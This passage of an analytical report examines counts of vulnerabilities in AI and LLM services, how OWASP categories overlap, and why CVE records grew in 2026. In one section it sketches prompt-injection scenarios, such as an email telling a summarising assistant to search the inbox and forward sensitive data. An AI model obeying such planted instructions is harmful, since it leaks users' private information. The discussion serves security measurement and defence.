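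Kaspersky's *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* (2026) reports 935 vulnerabilities in AI and LLM services in the second quarter of 2026, ten times as many as in the fourth quarter of 2025.

The number of critical flaws grew more slowly, almost fivefold, to 119. Most of the overall growth came from less severe flaws, so the critical share fell from roughly a quarter to 13%.

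Kaspersky's *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026* (2026) reports more than 200 new CVEs in OpenClaw, an AI agent. If the total of 935 includes them all, OpenClaw accounts for more than a fifth of it. Without those CVEs, the total would still be almost eight times the figure for late 2025.

Kaspersky sorted the flaws by CWE type and describes the main problems as weak access control, faulty authentication and authorization, and injection. That description leaves out flaws of an undetermined type, which have been the largest group in every quarter since the start of 2025. In CWE, "injection" covers older weaknesses such as SQL and command injection as well as prompt injection.

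The three AI products whose flaws Kaspersky explains in detail all had problems that an attacker can exploit without a model:

- OpenClaw's interface accepted a server address from a web link and sent the user's access token there.
- Dify, a platform for building AI applications, let a logged-in user reach internal services by altering a path.
- Open WebUI, a chat interface, let people pin messages in channels they had permission only to read.

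Kaspersky reports that the vulnerabilities organized hacking groups exploited in one quarter included one in Langflow, a tool for building language model applications. It calls this one of the first such cases involving AI technology.

The Kaspersky and Trend Micro counts don't form one series because Kaspersky also draws on GitHub advisories and a Russian government database, and the two companies define AI software differently. Trend Micro counted 756 flaws in LLM tools in 2025, an average of 189 per quarter, which is about twice Kaspersky's figure for the end of that year. Kaspersky's category therefore seems to have been narrower, which makes its later jump more striking. Kaspersky counted 935 flaws in three months, which is within the range of 900 to 1,300 that Trend Micro forecast for LLM tools in all of 2026.

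Neither company separates flaws that depend on a model from other flaws. If the number of flaws in AI services rose tenfold, the number caused by model calls could also have risen tenfold, or hardly risen.

### One attack with four labels

Sorting the flaws by OWASP category would help only if different people put the same case in the same category, and OWASP's own examples show that such agreement is hard to reach.

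In its 2025 entry on excessive agency, OWASP describes an assistant that summarizes a person's incoming email. The assistant needs only to read messages, but its mail tool can also send them. An attacker sends an email instructing the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. Someone recording this attack could choose any of four labels, depending on which part they consider most important.

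| Question about the attack | Label |
|---|---|
| How did the attacker influence the model? | Prompt injection |
| Did the application check the recipient and content before sending? | Improper output handling |
| Why could the model send email at all? | Excessive agency |
| What did the victim lose? | Sensitive information disclosure |

OWASP separates improper output handling from excessive agency, but an application can easily have both problems. Fixing either one might stop an attack.

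The 2023 list has similar overlaps. In one prompt injection scenario, hidden instructions on a web page make a model leak a user's conversation. In a very similar output handling scenario, a page makes a summarizing tool send sensitive content to an attacker's server. In another output handling scenario, a user can delete every table in a database by asking the model for the query. In 2025, OWASP listed unnecessary permission to delete data as an example of excessive agency.

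The overlap is worse in agentic applications. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten risks on its separate list for them.

The choice of label can change a ranking a lot. In the sample by Shifat and colleagues, 18 of 100 advisories involved prompt injection, 12 involved output handling, and ten of these involved both. If each advisory could have only one label and reviewers always chose the attacker's entry point, prompt injection would keep its 18 and output handling would have at most two. If they instead chose the code that used the output unsafely, output handling would keep its 12 and prompt injection would have at most eight.

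This could also explain part of prompt injection's twelfth place in the OWASP record. If the classifiers tended to label attacks by their result, many injections would have been counted under disclosure or excessive agency. Prompt injection could then have a low count even if it was a step in a large share of incidents.

### How output handling can rank last and still be common

Output handling ranks last, which seems to conflict with the study by Ma, Rong and colleagues, where it accounts for about 83% of the flaws that need a model.

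Comparing the two groups resolves most of the conflict, because OWASP's categories also include supply chain flaws, poisoned training data and false answers, which make up much of the wider record.

If 7% of vulnerabilities in software used with language models involve a model, as the first version of the same study found, then 70 out of every 1,000 do. If 83% of those 70 were output handling flaws, there would be 58 of them, or about 6% of the 1,000. Output handling flaws would then be most of the vulnerabilities that involve a model but only a small share of the total. This is only a rough illustration, because the 7% is based on a looser definition than the 83%.

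OWASP's ranking reflects urgency as well as frequency, since votes make up three-quarters of the weight. A practitioner who often sees output handling flaws might still rank them last because the defenses are well understood. The other study is biased in the opposite direction because it includes only flaws with working tests, which favors those that are easy to demonstrate.

The drop to tenth place is not a reason for developers to stop encoding output. The study of individual flaws is a better guide than the ranking to the danger in software that runs model-written code.

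### The predictions so far

The verdicts below are based on records available by December 2026. "Supported" means only that the evidence points in the predicted direction, because the comparison with 2028 cannot be made yet.

| Prediction for 2028 | Verdict so far |
|---|---|
| Output handling: more flaws, but a smaller share | Untestable |
| Disclosure: mostly retrieved or stored data | Untestable |
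| Excessive agency: the largest gain in share | Direction weakly supported, size untestable |
| Unbounded consumption: more flaws, mostly from long chains or reasoning | Growth unsupported, type untestable |
| Prompt injection: no leading model reliably resists it | Supported by attack tests, untestable from these records |
| Prompt injection: more advisories than in 2026 | Untestable |

Output handling's fall from second place to tenth in OWASP's ranking mainly shows a change in voters' opinions. The fall is consistent with the predicted loss of share but can't confirm it, because OWASP has only one collection of incidents and no earlier version to compare it with. The study by Ma, Rong and colleagues also gives a share for one collection, not for each year. Testing the prediction requires a yearly count of model-dependent flaws, which nobody has published.

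Disclosure stayed in second place, and the incident record matched the voters' ranking of it, but neither fact shows what kind of data leaked. OWASP's 2026 definitions also make the prediction harder to test. A leak of policy text that an application retrieved can count as hidden context exposure, so a reviewer who counted only the disclosure category could miss some of the leaks the prediction covers.

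The evidence for excessive agency is somewhat better. This risk rose in both later editions of the list, and the importance OWASP's voters gave it matched the incident record. Trend Micro's records for agentic AI also grew more than three times as fast as those for LLM tools in 2025, and their share of all AI vulnerabilities rose from 4.7% to 12.3%.

But Trend Micro classified products there, not types of flaw. The OpenClaw flaw that leaked a user's token was in an agent, but it had nothing to do with the model's powers. Some of the growth in agentic records surely comes from ordinary mistakes in new agent software, so that growth can't show that excessive agency's share of the flaws that need a model will rise by 15 percentage points.

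Unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth, but this is weak support for the prediction because, according to Mend.io, the rise came from practitioners' votes and not from the incident record. OWASP also counts attacks with stolen credentials in this category, which the prediction excludes. The record doesn't show whether the remaining cases came from long chains of calls or simple floods of requests.

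For prompt injection, the evidence on the first prediction comes from attack tests, and the results described earlier are consistent with it so far. Wilson, who once thought developers could largely avoid prompt injection with enough care, told ReversingLabs that he now considers it unavoidable and that attackers are improving faster than models. His view carries some weight because he changed his mind, but it is still an opinion.

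The incident record can't settle the second prediction about prompt injection either, because the prediction concerns a change in the number of advisories, and prompt injection's twelfth place is a rank from one collection. To count the advisories, reviewers would have to include every case in which injection was a step, however the case was labeled.

None of the predictions covers misinformation, although it ranks near the top of the incident record. The predictions started from flaws that an attacker could exploit, but a model can give a false answer without an attacker. A customer who loses money because of a false returns policy on the support page is just as badly off whether a seller planted it or the model made it up. Including answers that the model made up would add many cases to an incident count and lower every other category's share, even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

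## Does adoption explain the rise, or are people searching harder?

According to Kaspersky (2026), recorded flaws in AI services rose tenfold between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026. Ordinary software was increasingly calling language models over the same period, but recorded flaws were also rising in software unrelated to language models.

### Records for all software

The CVE Program publishes its records as files that anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* counts them by month, and its figures add up to these totals:

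| Period | CVE records | Compared with the same period a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 39,718 | Up 40% |
| 2025 | 47,801 | Up 20% |
| January to November 2026 | 106,057 | 2.5 times as many |

November 2026 had 17,223 records, more than all of 2020. Other totals for 2025 are slightly higher, partly because some people count identifiers that the program later rejected. *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* (Jericho, 2026) gives 48,175.

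A CVE record doesn't always describe a new flaw. Jericho compares the 2025 total with VulnDB, a commercial database that includes every CVE and many flaws without one. VulnDB tracked 44,146 vulnerabilities that year, so at least 4,000 of the CVEs didn't represent distinct vulnerabilities. Some described flaws from earlier years. Others were duplicates, because some researchers "farm" identifiers by reporting the same flaw in several nearly identical copies of a hobby program.

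### How much could adoption explain?

The figures for agent frameworks suggest that the use of model calls roughly doubles in a year, or grows about 1.4 times in six months. GitHub's repository count, which probably overstates growth, implies growth of about 1.7 times. Either way, a tenfold rise in flaws leaves a factor of six or seven that adoption doesn't explain.

The total number of CVE records grew by a factor of 1.6 over the same two quarters. Combined with the growth in adoption, that would have meant two or three times as many flaws in AI services, but the number rose tenfold.

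This arithmetic is rough because Kaspersky's starting figure was only about 94 flaws, and a single agent, OpenClaw, later added more than 200. The number of AI products that researchers can examine may also have grown faster than the use of model calls, but that number would have had to grow several-fold in six months to account for the difference.

Girnus and colleagues counted 80% more flaws in LLM tools in 2025, and the near-doubling of framework use could have produced that rise by itself. Adoption is therefore a plausible main cause of that growth, though similar growth rates don't prove it. It is a poor explanation for most of the jump in 2026.

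### AI systems that find vulnerabilities

Language models have become good at finding flaws in code. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find them on its own, and gave selected companies access through a program called Project Glasswing. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was one of them.

Searching harder can multiply the number of flaws found in a product that hardly changes. Firefox's developers released 61 security fixes in February, 76 in March and 423 in April, Cyber Daily (2026) reports. Mozilla attributed the jump to its work with Anthropic. Neither Firefox's code nor its user base grew nearly that much in two months, so nearly all of the increase must have come from searching. Other large companies had similar jumps. Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update, compared with 309 a year earlier, according to The Next Web.

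It is much harder to say how many CVE records came from AI systems. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Josh Bressers, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, who believes that AI-assisted searching is behind "a majority of what we're seeing". But it also reports that VulnCheck had credited only 442 CVEs to Anthropic by November 9, about 0.5% of the year's total.

These figures are compatible because the smaller one covers a single company and depends on who gets the credit. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) describes a flaw in the messaging program ActiveMQ whose finder called the work "80% Claude". A count based on credits would treat that flaw as a human discovery, so Bressers's estimate is believable, though it is a judgment rather than a measurement.

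Many AI-found flaws also don't have a CVE record yet. By November 2, Anthropic had 37,966 candidate findings and had reported 5,087 to the developers responsible, but those reports had led to only 733 advisories. Some candidates will turn out to be wrong, although outside security firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 they reviewed. The number of CVEs could keep rising for months even if adoption stopped and nobody found another flaw.

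AI systems also change which flaws get recorded. Securin's *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* reports that memory corruption made up 57.7% of the weakness labels on AI-discovered CVEs, but 19.0% of those on all CVEs from 2026. For injection flaws, the shares were 3.8% and 20.1%. If AI systems keep adding memory errors to the records, the share of injection flaws will fall even if developers introduce as many of them as before. The predictions for 2028 mostly avoid this problem because they count only flaws that could not exist without a model, and few of those are memory errors.

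### New identifiers for old flaws

Some of the growth came from changes in how organizations assign CVEs. In February 2026, FIRST, an association of security response teams, forecast 43,757 CVEs for the year. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) reports that by the end of April, the number was running 46% above the forecast.

Gamblin attributes most of the excess to GitHub and VulnCheck, two of the numbering authorities that can assign CVE identifiers. GitHub published 785 CVEs in the first four months of 2025 and 4,313 in the same months of 2026. VulnCheck's count rose from 26 to 837, largely because it assigned identifiers to flaws that no other authority had claimed. Gamblin says GitHub enlarged its team and began giving CVE identifiers to old advisories that had only a GitHub number. These flaws look new in the CVE records, although their advisories may be years old.

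GitHub emphasizes new reports in its explanation of the rise. Garrity quotes GitHub's Madison Oliver Ficorilli as saying that no single reporter accounts for more than about 3% of the volume and no single project for more than about 7%. Garrity thinks the most likely explanation is that many more people now have AI models that can find flaws in open-source code.

Both explanations could be partly right. Comparing the date of each GitHub advisory with the date of its CVE record would show how much of the growth came from old cases.

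Developers publish much of the open-source software for building with language models on GitHub, and the number of CVEs GitHub issued grew 5.5 times in a year. Flaws in AI tools should therefore be compared with flaws in other open-source projects rather than with all CVEs, which would probably make the unexplained part of the tenfold rise smaller. However, Kaspersky also reads GitHub's advisories directly, so it may have counted some of the older ones before they got a CVE.

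Similar changes in reporting happened before AI systems could find many flaws. Jericho points to 2021, when two companies specializing in security for WordPress, a program for building websites, became numbering authorities. The number of vulnerabilities rose by more than 6,000 that year. In 2024, the Linux kernel's developers began assigning their own CVEs, on the principle that "any bug could be a security bug".

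### Looking for a change in the trend

Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood*, published around the middle of 2026, tested whether AI had changed the growth of CVE records. The company fitted a segmented Poisson model to the monthly totals since 2017. A Poisson model is a standard choice for counts, and "segmented" means that the growth rate can change at certain dates. With one change, such a model can be written as

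log(expected CVEs in month t) = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − s)

Here, s is the month when the growth rate changes. Before then, the expected number is multiplied by e^b each month, and afterwards by e^(b + c). Empirical Security chose among possible models with the Bayesian Information Criterion, which rewards a close fit but penalizes extra parameters.

In the best model, growth sped up in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. So AI systems that find flaws can't have caused that change.

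The company then examined the 100 numbering authorities that publish the most CVEs. Only 24 had measurably sped up in the previous 18 months, while others had held steady or slowed down. Some, including VulnCheck, had been accelerating since they started publishing, so their growth wasn't evidence of a sudden increase in AI reports.

This method is a useful check on the claim that AI discovery had changed everything by mid-2026, but it can't identify causes. GitHub appears to have started publishing faster around the end of 2025, but the method can't distinguish AI-found flaws from old advisories with new identifiers. An authority can also receive twice as many reports and still publish at the same rate, because people have to review each one. Empirical Security itself stresses how much human work is involved.

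The records have also changed a lot since then. Epoch AI's monthly totals took more than three and a half years to quadruple after October 2022, then more than doubled between June and November 2026. Rerunning the model on the newer data would probably show another change. Empirical Security warns that the model predicts future numbers poorly because it assumes exponential growth within each segment.

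### Bounties and credit

The large share of reports from the bounty platform Huntr in the study by Wang and colleagues suggests that bug bounties influence which flaws get recorded. But the study's data end in October 2024, so they don't show whether bounties contributed to the jump in 2026. To find out, researchers would need Huntr and similar platforms to publish how much they paid and how many people submitted reports each quarter.

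AI systems may have strengthened the effect of bounties by making each report easier to produce. Garrity says that VulnCheck's service for reporting vulnerabilities received a very large number of submissions in early 2026. The first ones were mostly worthless, but their quality improved over the following months. The effects of payments and better tools would be hard to separate, since the same person may respond to both.

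### How definitions change the count

The number of AI vulnerabilities depends enormously on what counts as one.

| Source | What it counts | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency Security | CVEs it considers specific to AI frameworks and their use | 4 | 13 in part of the year |
| Cisco Talos | CVEs containing any of a list of AI-related keywords | 168 | 330 |
| Girnus and colleagues | Flaws in AI software and hardware | About 1,580 | 2,130 |

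The broadest count of AI vulnerabilities for 2024 is almost 400 times the narrowest. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) criticizes another company, Wallarm, for reporting more than 400 that year by including almost anything related to an API.

Fluency Security's count of four cases for 2024 is surely too low. All four involved prompt injection, but Wang and colleagues found 28 flaws involving unchecked model output between January 2023 and October 2024. Fluency Security's 2025 list includes flaws that don't need a model. Only three of the 13 involved prompt injection, and one was a crash in ASUS AI Suite 3, a program for adjusting a computer's motherboard.

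Girnus and colleagues' figure for 2025 is 500 times Fluency Security's figure for 2024, but there was no 500-fold rise, because the two figures are based on different definitions. Definitions can't explain all of the growth, though, because Talos used the same keywords for both years and its count still almost doubled.

A fixed list of keywords can measure different things over time. "Claude" and "Model Context Protocol" had no matches in 2024, and a newer product won't appear until someone adds its name to the list. A keyword can also match the name of whoever found the flaw, rather than the affected product. VulnCheck found 75 CVEs that mention "Anthropic", but 40 of them did so because the company's researchers had discovered the flaw. A Firefox flaw could therefore enter an AI count only because an AI company found it. Talos uses "Anthropic" as a keyword, so such matches could inflate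 its next annual count.

Changing definitions explain little of the tenfold rise Kaspersky reported if it used the same list of products throughout, but they could explain much more if it added products as they became popular.

### More code written by AI

Coding assistants could increase the number of flaws by helping people write more software or by introducing more mistakes per line, but they are probably not the main cause of the jump. AI agents' share of GitHub's pull requests more than doubled between March and September 2026, so much of that growth probably came too late to affect Kaspersky's second-quarter figure. Much of the general rise in CVEs also involves old code. Gamblin describes 271 of the flaws that an Anthropic model found in Firefox as "legacy bugs".

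AI-written code could matter more in AI products than in Firefox, because they are newer and their developers may rely heavily on coding assistants. Reviewers could test this by checking when each faulty line was added and whether an assistant wrote it. They would often have to guess, since developers don't always record that they used one.

A lot of AI-written software will never appear in these records. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) summarizes an argument by FIRST's forecasters that people will increasingly have AI generate small applications when they need them. Nobody is likely to request a CVE for a flaw in a program that one person used briefly.

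### What the records miss

The records also leave out many flaws that adoption does cause. The vendor of a hosted service can fix a flaw on its own servers. Customers then have nothing to update, so the vendor may never request a CVE. Microsoft published one for EchoLeak, but other vendors often don't. As more hosted services add model calls, they could therefore introduce many more flaws without adding many records.

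Advisories have no field for a model's role, as Shifat and colleagues noted, so someone has to read each one to find out whether a model played a role. With more than 17,000 new CVEs in a month, fewer people will have time to do that.

The National Vulnerability Database has also stopped trying to add details to every CVE. NIST added details to nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions grew faster than its staff could handle (NIST, 2026). Since April 15, 2026, it has prioritized CVEs that meet certain criteria, including whether the affected software is critical. It still lists the others, but labels them "Lowest Priority" and doesn't schedule them to have details added.

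A flaw in a little-known tool for building chatbots is less likely to qualify for added details from NIST than one in a widely used operating system. The flaw's record may then have only the details its publisher supplied, so flaws in small AI tools could seem to become rarer in NIST's data just as the number of reports was rising quickly. Users can email NIST to request details for a particular CVE, but doing this for thousands of CVEs would hardly be practical.

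### Studies that could separate the causes

The simplest study would divide the number of flaws specific to model calls by the number of deployed applications that make them. If both numbers doubled, the rate would stay the same, and adoption could explain the rise. A higher rate would mean developers were making more mistakes or researchers were finding more of them, but the rate wouldn't show which. The study would also need a reliable count of these applications, and no public one exists. Model providers could estimate it from their billing records.

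A second study would follow similar products before and after some of them added a model call. Suppose 200 website plug-ins added one in 2025 and 200 comparable plug-ins didn't. If recorded flaws rose from 20 to 60 in the first group and from 20 to 40 in the second, the general increase would account for a doubling, and the model calls might account for the remaining factor of 1.5.

The rise might also come from closer scrutiny, because a new AI feature could attract researchers who then find old flaws in the same plug-in. Reviewers would therefore need to separate the flaws that require a model from the rest. If reported flaws in old code also rose faster in plug-ins with AI features than in those without, extra searching would be the likely reason.

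A third study would hold search effort constant. The same testers would spend equal time on matched products with and without a model call, then repeat the search on versions from earlier years. Any change in the number of flaws found would then reflect the software rather than the effort.

This would once have been very expensive, but researchers could now give an AI system a fixed budget for each product. They would still have to verify its findings. Garrity reports that of five "confirmed" flaws that Mythos found in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, only one turned out to be a vulnerability. They would also need human testers to attack the running application, because an AI system that mostly finds memory errors could miss a call that refunds somebody else's order.

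Nobody appears to have published any of these three studies for model calls. The TicketOracle experiment came closest to the third. It used the same attacks with each of seven models, but it didn't include a version of the website without a model. Shifat and colleagues plan to compare LLM-related flaws with others over a longer period, including how people disclose them and how long repairs take. That would help with the second study, but it wouldn't show how hard people had searched for the flaws.
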